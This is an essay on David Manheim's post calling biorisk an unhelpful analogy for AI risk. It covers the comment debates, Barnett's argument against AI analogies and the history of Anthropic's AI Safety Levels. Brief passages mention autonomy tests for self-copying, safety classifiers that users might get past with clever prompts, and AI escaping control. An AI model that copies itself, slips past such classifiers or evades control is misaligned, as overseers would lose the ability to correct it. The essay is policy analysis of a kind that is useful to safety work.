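# David Manheim's "Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk"

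## What the post argues and what it leaves out

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* is a blog post of about 800 words by David Manheim, who researches both risks. He published it on 6 May 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Manheim argues that AI risk differs from biological risk in so many ways that lessons from one apply poorly to the other. He compares what each threat can attack, what people can do to limit the harm, and what rules and reporting systems exist.

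Manheim published the post on the EA Forum at 6:18 UTC and on LessWrong two minutes later, according to the lists of posts under his username, Davidmanheim. By March 2025 the EA Forum copy had 22 points from readers' votes and 4 comments. By October 2025 the LessWrong copy had 4 points and 17 comments.

Manheim founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a research and policy group in Israel, and heads its research and policy work. His short biography also lists a visiting lectureship at the Technion, an Israeli technical university. Open Philanthropy's *David Manheim — Research on Existential Risk from Infectious Disease* records a $65,308 contract for a project that gathered evaluations of the risk that infectious disease ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Foresight Institute's *David Manheim* gives his two main subjects as biosecurity and AI alignment,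 the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. Three weeks after the post, ALTER announced that it had joined a US government consortium on AI safety and that Manheim would consult for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, mostly on biorisk and on risks where AI and biology meet. He therefore worked in both of the fields the post compares, and had no obvious reason to play down the risks of either.

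Manheim uses "biorisk" to mean catastrophic harm from natural disease, biological accidents and biological weapons. He uses "AI risk" to cover the damage AI systems do to society, careless or intentional misuse of very capable systems, and direct danger from systems that act on their own. The last category refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would exceed them. Both kinds of risk include accidents and misuse, but AI risk has no equivalent of natural disease, and pathogens can't make plans as autonomous AI systems might.

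Manheim notes that researchers have compared the two risks extensively and that the comparison has directly inspired policies. (For example, the AI company Anthropic's safety levels borrow from laboratory biosafety levels.) He lists disanalogies, which are differences between the two risks that mean a conclusion about one may not hold for the other. Under each heading, he writes a paragraph on biology and then a parallel one on AI.

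### Attack surface

In computer security, an attack surface is everything through which a threat can do harm. Manheim writes that a pathogen's attack surface is the host's body, which he thinks helps defenders a good deal. Human bodies are nearly static, so researchers who find a defence can expect the bodies it protects to be much the same next year. Eons of adaptation have also left those bodies more or less defensible. They are the subject of enormous research, and the understanding of how to fight pathogens keeps growing.

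Manheim calls the attack surface for AI nearly unlimited. It includes computer systems, which are badly insecure and which people depend on more every year; courts, governments and social institutions; infrastructure and economies so interconnected that nobody understands them well; and human bodies. He sees little sign that many of these are robust. They can fail in many ways, and nobody built them to withstand attack.

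If that is right, vaccine developers and doctors can concentrate on one kind of target and build on what they learn about it, while people defending against AI would have to protect systems that share almost nothing with one another, several of which change from year to year.

A LessWrong commenter rejected the biological half of the contrast, objecting that pathogens can also attack agriculture and ecosystems. Manheim replied that these hosts generally follow the same logic as people do. By that logic, a wheat plant or a cow is also a fairly static target, well adapted and better understood with each decade. The reply is sound for the organisms themselves but less convincing for what happens once they die. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pointed out that an attack on crops could bring food shortages, mass starvation or economic instability, and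 Manheim puts economies on the AI side of the contrast, as something complex and poorly understood. A human pandemic also does part of its damage through such indirect effects. A narrower contrast still seems fair: a pathogen has to infect a living host before anything else happens, whereas an AI system could start almost anywhere.

Another commenter, whose experience of immunology dated from more than ten years earlier, disputed the idea that people understand the fight against pathogens well. The commenter granted that Manheim's word "increasingly" was technically true, since the field now has models where it once had none, but thought few immunologists would call their field well understood. In the commenter's experience, the answer to most basic practical questions had been "it depends", often on things nobody yet knew. The commenter gave the example of a new peptide vaccine, which trains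 the immune system on a short piece of a viral protein. Sometimes the immune system then attacks the body's own tissue because it resembles that piece, a problem called cross-reactivity. The commenter wrote that an immunologist asked in advance whether a given peptide would cause this would recommend laboratory tests and then trials, and that no off-the-shelf software could answer the question.

Manheim conceded that immunology has no exact model like those in physics, and that the uncertainty is huge. Of the two points he then made, the first seems much stronger. Immunologists have gold-standard methods that are expensive but produce answers everyone accepts. With AI, he wrote, nobody can verify that a system works or is safe without deploying it, and even deployment reveals little about how people might misuse it later. His original sentence was about how much people know, but this defence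 is about whether they have an agreed way to learn what they don't know. That is a better contrast, and the commenter's own example supports it, because running the tests would answer the question.

His other point was that prediction has improved. He cited a model by Zhang and colleagues that is about 70% accurate, enough in his view to narrow the field of candidates before laboratory tests and trials. How useful that accuracy is depends on how common the problem is. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate peptides would cross-react, and that a model is right 70% of the time about both harmful and harmless ones. Discarding everything it flags removes 7 of the 10 bad candidates and 27 of the 90 good ones. That leaves 66 candidates, 3 of them bad, so the share of bad candidates falls from 10% to about 4.5%. A developer would have fewer candidates to test but would still have to run every test on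 those that remain, and Manheim claimed only that the model could narrow the field. With the same invented numbers, though, a program that called every peptide safe would be 90% accurate and useless, so an accuracy figure alone doesn't establish much about how well anyone understands immunity.

### Mitigation

Manheim writes that people have explored the ways to make pandemics less likely or less severe well, and have many partially effective systems running. He puts global health funding on the order of tens of trillions of dollars a year and says governments and others have at times turned much of it directly to fighting pandemics. Decades of sustained work on laboratory accidents have greatly reduced their rate in both clinical and research laboratories, though he calls the effort "manifestly insufficient" to stop them all. An international treaty bans biological weapons, and states consider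 a breach unacceptable. He counts only a few small, unsuccessful attempts in recent decades.

In 2024, Manheim saw very little in place to manage AI risk. Ideas for reducing the risks, whether from misuse or from AI's wider effects on society, were almost entirely theoretical, and the effect of new laws such as the European Union's AI Act was unclear. He estimated that at most a few thousand people worked on managing the risks, with "optimistically a few tens of millions of dollars" a year between them and no clarity about how to respond to different problems. He wrote that harmful accidents with existing systems were "more common than not", both for poorly tested systems and for those whose developers had safety in mind. No international law banned dangerous development or deliberate misuse, and he saw no norms against them either. He thought the risk was almost certainly growing far faster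 than the response.

The two sums of money differ by a factor of around a million, but the larger covers health spending in general and the smaller covers only work on the dangers of AI. Manheim uses the larger figure because so much of that spending can be redirected in an emergency, which makes it a measure of what defenders could mobilise. By that standard, the engineers and computing budgets of the AI companies might count as well, since they could also be redirected, but he leaves them out. Including them would shrink the gap a great deal. Hospitals and health ministries would still have the advantage of practice in redirecting resources during an emergency, which AI companies did not have in 2024.

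The treaty is a different sort of evidence because it addresses only one part of biorisk, by binding states that might build weapons. It doesn't address natural outbreaks, and laboratory precautions can't stop a state that has decided to violate it. Biology's advantage here comes from several systems that developed to address separate problems, so anyone who wants to copy "the biological approach" for AI would first have to say which ones they mean.

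### Standards

Doctors and health authorities work under mandatory standards for reporting disease, collecting data, and tracking and responding to outbreaks. Everyone involved knows which national and international bodies receive the reports. Laboratories have clear rules for handling pathogens, and Manheim considers them largely effective when people follow them. But he writes that the requirements to follow these rules are weak and often ignored, although they extend to work whose danger is only speculative. He adds that policymakers are considering improvements, and that researchers mostly accept the precautions because their own safety depends on them.

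As Manheim saw it in 2024, the AI field had not settled what to report or what incident data to collect. It was unclear whether companies or users had to report even incidents they admitted were worrying, and no body existed to receive such reports. There were no standards for developing new and risky systems. Developers themselves admitted that the available safeguards would not be enough for the systems they said they were trying to build. Nothing required them to use those safeguards, and prevailing norms were against it. Policymakers were divided on whether to impose any safeguards, and many researchers actively opposed doing so, calling the dangers absurd or theoretical.

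The remark about personal safety may be the most durable part of this contrast. Someone who mishandles a dangerous virus is likely to be the first person it infects. A programmer who releases a flawed AI system usually runs no special risk, because the harm falls on users or strangers. Manheim makes only the point about biology explicitly, but the point about AI follows. Governments could create a reporting body for AI in a year or two if they chose to, but they would find it much harder to give AI developers the personal motive for caution that laboratory workers already have.

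### How far the conclusion goes

Manheim's conclusion is milder than his title. He writes that different fields need different kinds of safety systems, degrees of caution and conceptual models, but that the disanalogies are not enough on their own to rule out similar strategies in the two fields, once people understand the limits. He offers them as "a reminder and a caution against analogizing". Early in the post, he allows that comparison can be useful as an analytic tool, but says he finds the disanalogies "much more compelling than the analogies". Several commenters objected to that sentence and to the title, doubting whether an analogy can be unhelpful in general.

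Suppose someone argues that AI companies should report incidents to a central body because hospitals report disease to one. In the milder version of the argument, Manheim's contrasts undermine that reason, since hospitals know what counts as a case of measles, but in 2024 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident. The proposal might still be a good one, but its supporters would have to argue for it from facts about AI.

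His own list could start that argument. Much of what he says under mitigation and standards describes things that biology has and AI lacked, such as money, a treaty and somewhere to send a report. These are differences in what people had built by 2024, and they are hardly a reason against building what AI lacked. Manheim was trying to build some of it. The ALTER update that followed the post also announced a preprint called *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. By mid-2026, ALTER (2026) described its main work as AI policy and standards, including contributions to international technical standards on human oversight of AI and on the risks of generative systems. Of the three contrasts, the one about attack surface is the most likely to give a reason to expect a borrowed strategy to fail. It concerns what the two threats can reach, and no treaty or budget would make an economy as stable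 and well studied as a human body.

Manheim asks for careful comparison, one feature at a time. He doesn't propose another analogy to replace biorisk, such as nuclear weapons or computer viruses, and he doesn't provide a general framework for AI risk.

### Biological attacks that use AI

Manheim also sets aside, in a single parenthesis, the way the two risks interact, which he calls "a critical but different topic". This matters for anyone citing the title, because a person could reject the analogy between AI and pathogens and still worry that an AI system could help someone make a pathogen. The exclusion is slightly odd, since Manheim lists human bodies among the things AI could attack, and an engineered disease is one of the more obvious ways to do it.

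He took up that question in early 2026, in an interview with Transformer. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," he said. The article distinguishes chatbots, which gather and explain existing knowledge, from biological design tools, which predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. A chatbot might help an amateur through a known procedure. Making a dangerous new organism would require the design tools, which are hard to use without training. His comment that biorisk is not one thing is slightly at odds with the 2024 post, which treats biorisk as a single term with a single attack surface.

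Manheim said the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people don't want to do it: "They're busy." Those who do want to seldom have the expertise and resources. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. The cult had made enough sarin to kill far more people but had not worked out where or how to release it, so its members punctured plastic bags with umbrella tips and let the liquid leak onto the floor of the trains. Sarin is a chemical, but working out where and how to release germs is also difficult. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, said in the same article that this operational side of an attack is less well understood. Most tests of AI models cover the laboratory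 work.

Manheim still worried about the worst case, a custom-built pathogen that is both lethal and highly contagious. Experts doubted at the time that even the best virologists could make one with the AI models then available. Asked how far away it was, he said he wasn't sure, and that this was "very, very worrying". The evidence on lesser threats was mixed. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. But when the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices real laboratory tasks, only 5 to 7% completed the three core ones, and novices with an AI model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. That trial used a model from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

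Manheim thought that the great majority of what people should do about biorisk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agreed. The article's leading example of such a measure was screening orders for synthetic DNA, which no American law then required. For AI, Manheim proposed that developers leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of their training data altogether. This would make the models less useful for some research but "very hard to misuse", and he suspected the tradeoff was worthwhile.

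## Can an analogy be unhelpful in general?

The main dispute in the comments on *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* was about the title. The objector signs as "Steve" and is almost certainly Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who often comments on LessWrong. He objected that the title and introduction invite readers to add up the similarities between biorisk and AI risk, subtract the differences and get a single score, a "General Factor of Analogizability". He didn't dispute the three contrasts themselves. He thinks no such score exists. In his view, whether an analogy is good depends on whether the two things are alike in the respect it relies on, so nobody can judge it without knowing what point the speaker is making.

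Byrnes asked whether the analogies between himself and Manheim were more or less compelling than the disanalogies. The two men are extremely similar if the conversation is about heart physiology across the animal kingdom, but probably quite different if it is about films or exercise routines. Byrnes thinks the question is meaningless without a topic. He had the same objection to Manheim's statement that the disanalogies between AI and biology are more compelling than the analogies. He wrote that a disanalogy can invalidate someone's point or fail to, but it can't be compelling in itself.

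Byrnes also worried about how people would use the post, and imagined two conversations. In the first, one person suggests that the world might badly under-invest in protection against catastrophe even after a "warning shot" from AI, meaning a smaller disaster that shows what could follow. They point out that COVID made the harm of a new pandemic obvious to everyone on Earth and still didn't lead to enough preparation. A second person calls them an idiot and cites Manheim's post as proof that biorisk is nothing like AI.

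In the second conversation, one speaker says that technology and spreading knowledge are always good, so developers should make superintelligent AI open source as soon as possible. The other speaker imagines a recipe that would let anyone start a novel pandemic with widely available equipment, and asks whether it would be praiseworthy to post it on a blog and advertise the blog on a billboard in Times Square. The first speaker replies with the same insult and the same link. Byrnes asked Manheim whether he sided with the speaker who cites him.

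### Manheim's reply

Manheim agreed that an ideal reasoner would separate the similarities from the differences, but argued that real people don't. In the discussions he had seen, people either drew the comparison carefully and discussed the differences, or made bad analogies. He thought the analogies people were using to explain AI were, on the whole, misleading.

Manheim then reworked Byrnes's example. Suppose he had recently heard people say that anyone who dislikes Steve will probably dislike David, or that the two must agree on how to discuss AI risk because both are concerned about it. He would feel comfortable saying that Steve is, in general, an unhelpful analog for David, and that these people should be much more careful. This is a good reply, because general warnings like this are common and people understand them. A doctor who has seen how patients use internet forums might tell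 them that forums are a poor guide to their symptoms, without meaning that every post is wrong.

As for the two conversations, Manheim quoted the post's mild conclusion, which leaves room for parallel approaches. Anyone who used the post to dismiss the COVID argument would be misreporting it. He granted that people could cite the title and rely on nobody reading the post, and suggested two replacements. The first only added the word "Often" to the existing title, and the second called biorisk "Misleading as a General Analogy" for AI risk. Byrnes called both improvements but said the sentences about compelling disanalogies were also a problem. Manheim kept the original title.

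The first replacement would be true if most uses of the comparison went wrong. The second is about comparisons that don't specify in what respect the two risks are alike, and it could be true even if such comparisons were rare. A third suggestion, from the comments, is that the biorisk analogy is "over-used". This is about its place in public debate and leaves open whether the analogy is helpful.

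### Whether anyone can explain AI without analogies

One commenter accepted Manheim's argument for technical discussions but not for beginners. The commenter had found that a one-sentence comparison was the fastest way to explain the idea to a total amateur, and thought its first four words could convey perhaps 30% of the case for AI risk. Manheim replied that he was arguing exactly the opposite. He wrote that experts already want to compare carefully, so it is people addressing the general public who should stop using "rhetorical shortcuts that imply wrong and misleading things".

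The next commenter, quite possibly Byrnes again, replied that nobody can stop using analogies, and linked to a book arguing that people cannot communicate, or even think, without them. The book is probably *Surfaces and Essences*, by the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (2013) and Emmanuel Sander, which describes thinking as an incessant, unconscious search for links to past experience. Someone who hears that AI runs on computer chips will think of other things that run on chips, and some of those memories will help while others mislead. Even the word "system" brings other things to mind in this way. The commenter offered to find misleading analogies in any introduction to AI risk that Manheim endorsed.

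The same commenter gave an example of a good analogy. A speaker says that it is wonderful for millions of hobbyists to invent new programming languages, but that nobody wants millions of hobbyists inventing new viruses or new ways to enrich uranium. The speaker then promises to explain why AI belongs in the second group. The speaker uses the viruses only to show that such a group exists, and an attentive listener knows that the argument about AI is still to come.

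Manheim agreed that people need analogies and listed some he would accept. One was that AI progress is exponential and that COVID showed the need to intervene early against exponential growth. (If infections double every three days, a government that waits ten days faces about ten times as many.) Another was that AI can proliferate as nuclear weapons can. A third was that countries will pursue AI because it seems powerful, as they have pursued biological weapons, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. He strongly opposed the general claims that AI poses uncontrollable risks as pathogens do and that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". He wrote that these claims ignore the specifics, and so the analogy fails.

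The comparisons Manheim accepts all come with a reason that a listener can check. His distinction between these and the ones he rejects is less clear than he suggests, though, because the first claim he rejects is also about a specific feature, uncontrollability. The problem with that claim is its vagueness. People have eradicated smallpox but can't stop the common cold, so a listener can't tell from "uncontrollable like a pathogen" how hard the risk is to control.

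Another commenter thought the post refuted its own title, because Manheim had shown biorisk to be an "extremely helpful (but not exact)" analogy by working through the similarities and then the differences. That seems right about Manheim's own use of the analogy, but it doesn't answer his complaint about people who hear the comparison and never work through it.

### Barnett's argument against AI analogies

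Four months earlier, Manheim had defended analogies. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argued that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments in favour of particular positions on AI risk, and that speakers often mean them that way. He collected ten examples, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's comparison of AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out. Barnett thinks such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, but make people feel they have a model of those systems, even when the speaker isn't offering one.

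Barnett's main charge is that people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee over a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that an animal can turn on the people who raised it, and the retriever shows that it can stay friendly, but neither shows how likely those outcomes are for AI. Barnett wrote that to use comparisons as evidence of likelihood, people would have to search for all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit them, and work out how often each outcome occurs. He wanted people to rely mainly on detailed arguments about AI itself.

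Manheim replied the next day that Barnett wasn't really offering an alternative, because the AI systems in question didn't exist yet and Barnett had given neither an explicit model of them nor concrete predictions. Barnett had called his expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, but Manheim pointed out that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, from moving in a straight line, and described the result as "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". He added that with an open analogy, at least everyone can see what the argument is. A commenter would make a similar point to Manheim in May. Manheim's position didn't change much between January and May, since in January he also thought that analogies could be slippery and would benefit from concrete predictions.

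Chris Leong, another commenter on Barnett's post, argued that most people need something concrete, so a writer who uses one analogy should also present a plausible rival and explain why the first fits better, or where AI falls between the two. For biorisk, a writer could present both an engineered virus and ordinary software that companies patch every month, then argue which of them a runaway AI would resemble. That would answer Barnett's charge of selective choice fairly well, though it would make the explanation longer.

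### Cybersecurity as a closer comparison

On the EA Forum, a commenter thanked Manheim for separating biorisk from AI risk and suggested that biosecurity is more like cybersecurity. The commenter often drew parallels between the two when thinking about how to screen DNA orders. The fields also sometimes overlap, because laboratories and companies store dangerous genetic sequences on computers.

Manheim answered aspect by aspect, much as Byrnes would have wanted. He wrote that when limiting a biological risk depends on keeping information secret, the problem is very similar to cybersecurity and requires it. The same is true of AI when the danger is a leak of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He agreed that many of the differences between AI and biology disappear when AI is compared with computer security instead. But he wasn't sure that cybersecurity was a good analogy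 for biorisk more generally, and he had heard that computer security specialists often dislike comparing computer viruses to biological ones.

Applying cybersecurity to AI is sometimes hardly an analogy at all. A thief who copies model weights from a company's server has committed a computer break-in, so the company can use ordinary security knowledge without having to argue that the two cases are alike. That makes cybersecurity a safer guide than biology for this one problem. It is less useful when the owner has released the model on purpose, or when the model causes harm while doing its normal work.

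### Three inferences tested

In an argument by analogy, some feature of biorisk leads to a conclusion about biorisk, AI risk shares that feature, and so the conclusion holds for AI risk too. A difference between the two risks damages the argument only if it affects that feature. Byrnes's two conversations and the claim Manheim most opposes are good test cases.

The COVID argument relies on how governments and voters behave after a disaster, which has little to do with what a virus can attack. Manheim's contrast in mitigation is relevant, but it supports the argument. If a field with a treaty and an enormous budget prepares too little after a pandemic, a much smaller and newer field will probably struggle too. His contrast in standards also supports it, because health agencies could count COVID cases, whereas people might argue for months over whether an AI accident was a warning shot. A critic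 could object that one pandemic is a small sample, or that a small field is easier to expand than a large one. But Byrnes's speaker only called under-investment "not inconceivable", and one example is enough to show that something is possible, as with Barnett's chimpanzee.

The pandemic recipe is used differently, as a counterexample. The other person has claimed that spreading knowledge is always good, and one case of harmful knowledge refutes that whether or not AI resembles a pathogen, so Manheim's contrasts don't affect the refutation. The speaker needs a likeness only for the further conclusion that nobody should release a superintelligent AI to the public. That conclusion relies on a release irreversibly giving great destructive power to anyone who wants it. Manheim's contrasts again strengthen the argument, because a wider attack surface and weaker defences would make such a release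 more dangerous. A difference he doesn't list could weaken it. A pandemic recipe is of little use to anyone but an attacker, while defenders could also use a powerful AI, for instance to find and repair flaws in software. Supporters of open release would have to show that this benefit outweighs the harm.

The third inference, that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens, is much weaker. Rules for pathogens work as well as they do because specialists know which organisms are dangerous, laboratories can keep them in sealed rooms, and the staff would be the first to fall ill. Manheim's contrasts affect nearly all of these conditions. Developers had no agreed standards for risky new systems when he wrote, they don't share the laboratory worker's personal danger, and an AI system can do harm in far more ways than a pathogen, which has to infect a body. Someone could still defend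 a narrower version, that companies should guard model weights against theft as laboratories guard dangerous samples, because it relies only on the thief being able to do harm with what was stolen.

The two arguments Byrnes wanted to protect hold up, and the one Manheim rejected fails as it stands. Judging by their comments, neither would dispute these results.

### Where the two sides part

They still disagree about whether a general verdict means anything. Byrnes's view is most convincing when people know which feature their argument relies on, but often they don't. Medical researchers test drugs on mice before they fully understand how the drugs work, and they trust the results to some degree because mice and humans share so much biology. The overall likeness is itself evidence. Someone who borrows a safety practice from biology may also know that it worked there without knowing quite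 why, and a long list of differences between biology and AI is then a reason to expect less from it. Byrnes could fairly respond that mice are a good guide for some drugs and a poor one for others, so even this verdict depends on the subject.

A general verdict also makes sense as a claim about frequency, which is how Manheim's "Often" title reads. The claim would then be about what share of the comparisons people actually draw between biorisk and AI risk rely on a feature the two don't have in common. A list of disanalogies can't establish that share, because it depends on what people say.

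This leads to their other disagreement, about how audiences use analogies. Most of the evidence in these threads is personal impression. Manheim relied on the discussions he had seen. Barnett, from a memory he called unreliable, thought that LessWrong readers objected much more to comparing AIs with domesticated animals than they would to comparing them with aliens. A commenter, very probably Byrnes, replied that those readers might simply have disagreed with the point he was making. There is also a lot of material to study. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 ways of framing AI, including as a brain, a tool and a weapon. Maas warned that careless analogies can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws once they become entrenched.

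Researchers could estimate how often the analogy relies on a feature AI lacks by collecting speeches, articles and testimony that compare AI with biorisk, and recording which feature each argument relies on and whether AI shares it. They could measure the effect on readers with an experiment in which one group reads a plain account of AI risk, a second reads the same account with a bare comparison to pathogens, and a third reads it with both the comparison and the feature it rests on. All three groups would then answer questions about things the text never claimed, such as whether a laboratory could contain a dangerous AI as it contains a virus. If only the second group answered wrongly, naming the feature would be enough to prevent the harm, and explainers could keep the analogy. If the third group also answered wrongly, Manheim's advice to drop such shortcuts would have much stronger support.

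The same experiment could test Byrnes's fear. Researchers would show some readers only the title of Manheim's post, then give everyone the COVID argument and ask how convincing it was. Byrnes's objection to the title assumes careless readers as much as Manheim's objection to the analogy does.

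## A policy modelled on biosafety levels

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim says that comparing AI risk to biorisk has inspired policies, but he doesn't name any. The clearest example is the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in September 2023. They are a good test of his warning because Anthropic adapted the biosafety levels that biologists already used and published a log of what it changed over the next three years.

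### From organisms to models

The four biosafety levels (BSLs) are sets of precautions for laboratory work with organisms. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with organisms that don't infect healthy adults, such as the harmless strains of *E. coli* used in school experiments. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as HIV. Laboratories restrict who can enter, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for any work that might cause splashes. Level 3 is for organisms that can kill people who inhale them, such as SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Ventilation draws air into the laboratory so that germs don't drift out. Level 4 is for Ebola virus and other lethal organisms, most of which have no vaccine or treatment. Staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

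The required biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. A technician who tests blood for HIV usually works at level 2, but someone who grows the virus in bulk needs level 3. In both cases, the staff generally know what they are dealing with before they choose the level.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) described its levels as "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety standards. The policy covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

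| Level | Organisms (BSL) | AI models (ASL, 2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless to healthy adults: laboratory *E. coli* | No risk of catastrophe: a language model from 2018, a chess program |
| 2 | Moderate hazard: HIV | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be much use: Claude 2 |
| 3 | Potentially lethal if inhaled: SARS-CoV-2 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy: no model yet |
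| 4 | Lethal, mostly without vaccine or treatment: Ebola virus | Left for later |

A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it could complete half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic would count abilities that further training or better tools could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. If its models became too capable for its precautions, the company would pause training or delay release until the precautions caught up.

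The precautions came in two kinds. Containment measures protected the model's weights from theft and limited the danger of merely having the model. Deployment measures limited what users could do with it. Only containment has a real counterpart in biosafety, because level-4 laboratories keep pathogens such as Ebola away from the public, whereas AI companies train models for millions of people to use.

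The promise to pause also came from the general idea of a responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Some of the policy's successes and failures therefore come from that idea rather than from the comparison with biosafety.

### Levels for models that did not exist

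The main difficulty, which Anthropic saw from the start, was that the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels contain pathogens that exist. The company called this "building the airplane while flying it". Its solution was to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before any ASL-4 model, and so on.

An early critic on LessWrong made the same contrast, noting that the designers of the biosafety levels could fill each one with named pathogens, whereas the AI levels had to be speculative. Anthropic also set no top level, while biosafety stops at level 4. The critic still thought the policy was much better than building larger models without one, and praised Anthropic for planning its finances so that it could afford to pause. But the critic was not convinced that continuing until test results required a stop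 was much better than stopping at once.

A change to the autonomy test soon showed how speculative the levels were. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped using the test as a trigger for ASL-3 in October 2024, because it now believed that the abilities in question didn't call for such strict safeguards. It kept the test as a checkpoint that would prompt a closer look. The test had been half of the definition of ASL-3 for 13 months, and no model had yet needed that level.

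In the same update, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it only for sets of safeguards. In March 2025, it withdrew its promise to define each level's tests in advance, explaining that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The timing looks poor, since the company put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect less than two months later, about when the old promise would have mattered. But the reason is good. A virus has a fairly stable set of traits that a committee can weigh together, but a model might be excellent at biology and mediocre at running a long project alone. Its successor might have improved at only one of these, and a single number would not show which.

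### Moving down a level

The LessWrong critic accepted one part of the comparison. Anthropic had written in a footnote that a model could move from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against the threat improved. The critic thought this was as sensible as moving a pathogen from BSL-4 to BSL-3 once doctors can treat the disease. In practice, biologists are cautious about doing so. Laboratories still handle live Ebola virus at BSL-4, although there has been a licensed vaccine since 2019 and antibody treatments since 2020. But the principle is sound in both fields, because better defences make a pathogen or a model less dangerous.

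The footnote also allowed a model to move to a lower level if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. The critic objected to this. Suppose people can't currently find plans for small killer drones through Google, and then someone publishes them. It isn't obvious that an AI model should then be allowed to provide them, and a company whose model leaks such plans would have a reason to want them published. The critic added that if Google reports suspicious searches for bomb instructions to the police and an AI company doesn't, the same instructions are more dangerous coming from the AI. Anthropic had partly foreseen the incentive problem, since it refused to count information from other companies' language models.

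Biosafety is little help with this question. A laboratory worker has to contain a virus even if its genetic sequence has been published, because publication doesn't make the sample any less infectious. But a model is dangerous partly because of the information people can get from it, so its danger depends on what they could have learned elsewhere.

A commenter on the critique who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories found the comparison a good metaphor, but complained that Anthropic's commitments were voluntary, so politicians could point to them and appear to have dealt with the risk without doing anything. The commenter also wanted professional risk managers to help write the commitments. As Manheim noted, the requirements to follow biosafety rules are weak too, so the fields differ less on this point than they first seem to. The larger difference is in who writes the rules. Two federal agencies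 publish the American biosafety levels, so a laboratory that can't afford a level-4 suite can't redefine level 4.

### ASL-3 in practice and the 2026 rewrite

In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the models it thought might need them. At the time, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Anthropic (2026) later judged that ASL-3 had worked, at a reasonable cost to the company. The need to comply had pushed its engineers to build better classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

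Classifiers are a deployment measure, so the best evidence that the scheme works comes from the half that wasn't taken from biosafety. The containment half became slightly weaker in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, when the company exempted itself from protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing a model, and that they were more likely to get past its safeguards with a clever prompt than to obtain stolen weights. That may well be right about AI, but it differs greatly from biosafety, where the main concern is the people inside the laboratory.

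Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The announcement listed three reasons the old structure no longer worked. The first was that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

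The second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act. The third was that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that the strictest of its security standards, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

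Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, which it said it couldn't promise to do alone. It also replaced its firm commitment to pause with a promise to delay development in specified cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong safeguards. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

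A short appendix to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current in mid-November, covers what remains of the levels. Anthropic still uses them to describe its current safeguards, and it promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections" against known chemical and biological weapons. For future models, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what a developer would have to argue, and about which attackers, to show that a model is safe. Each danger has its own thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon (CB-1) but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2).

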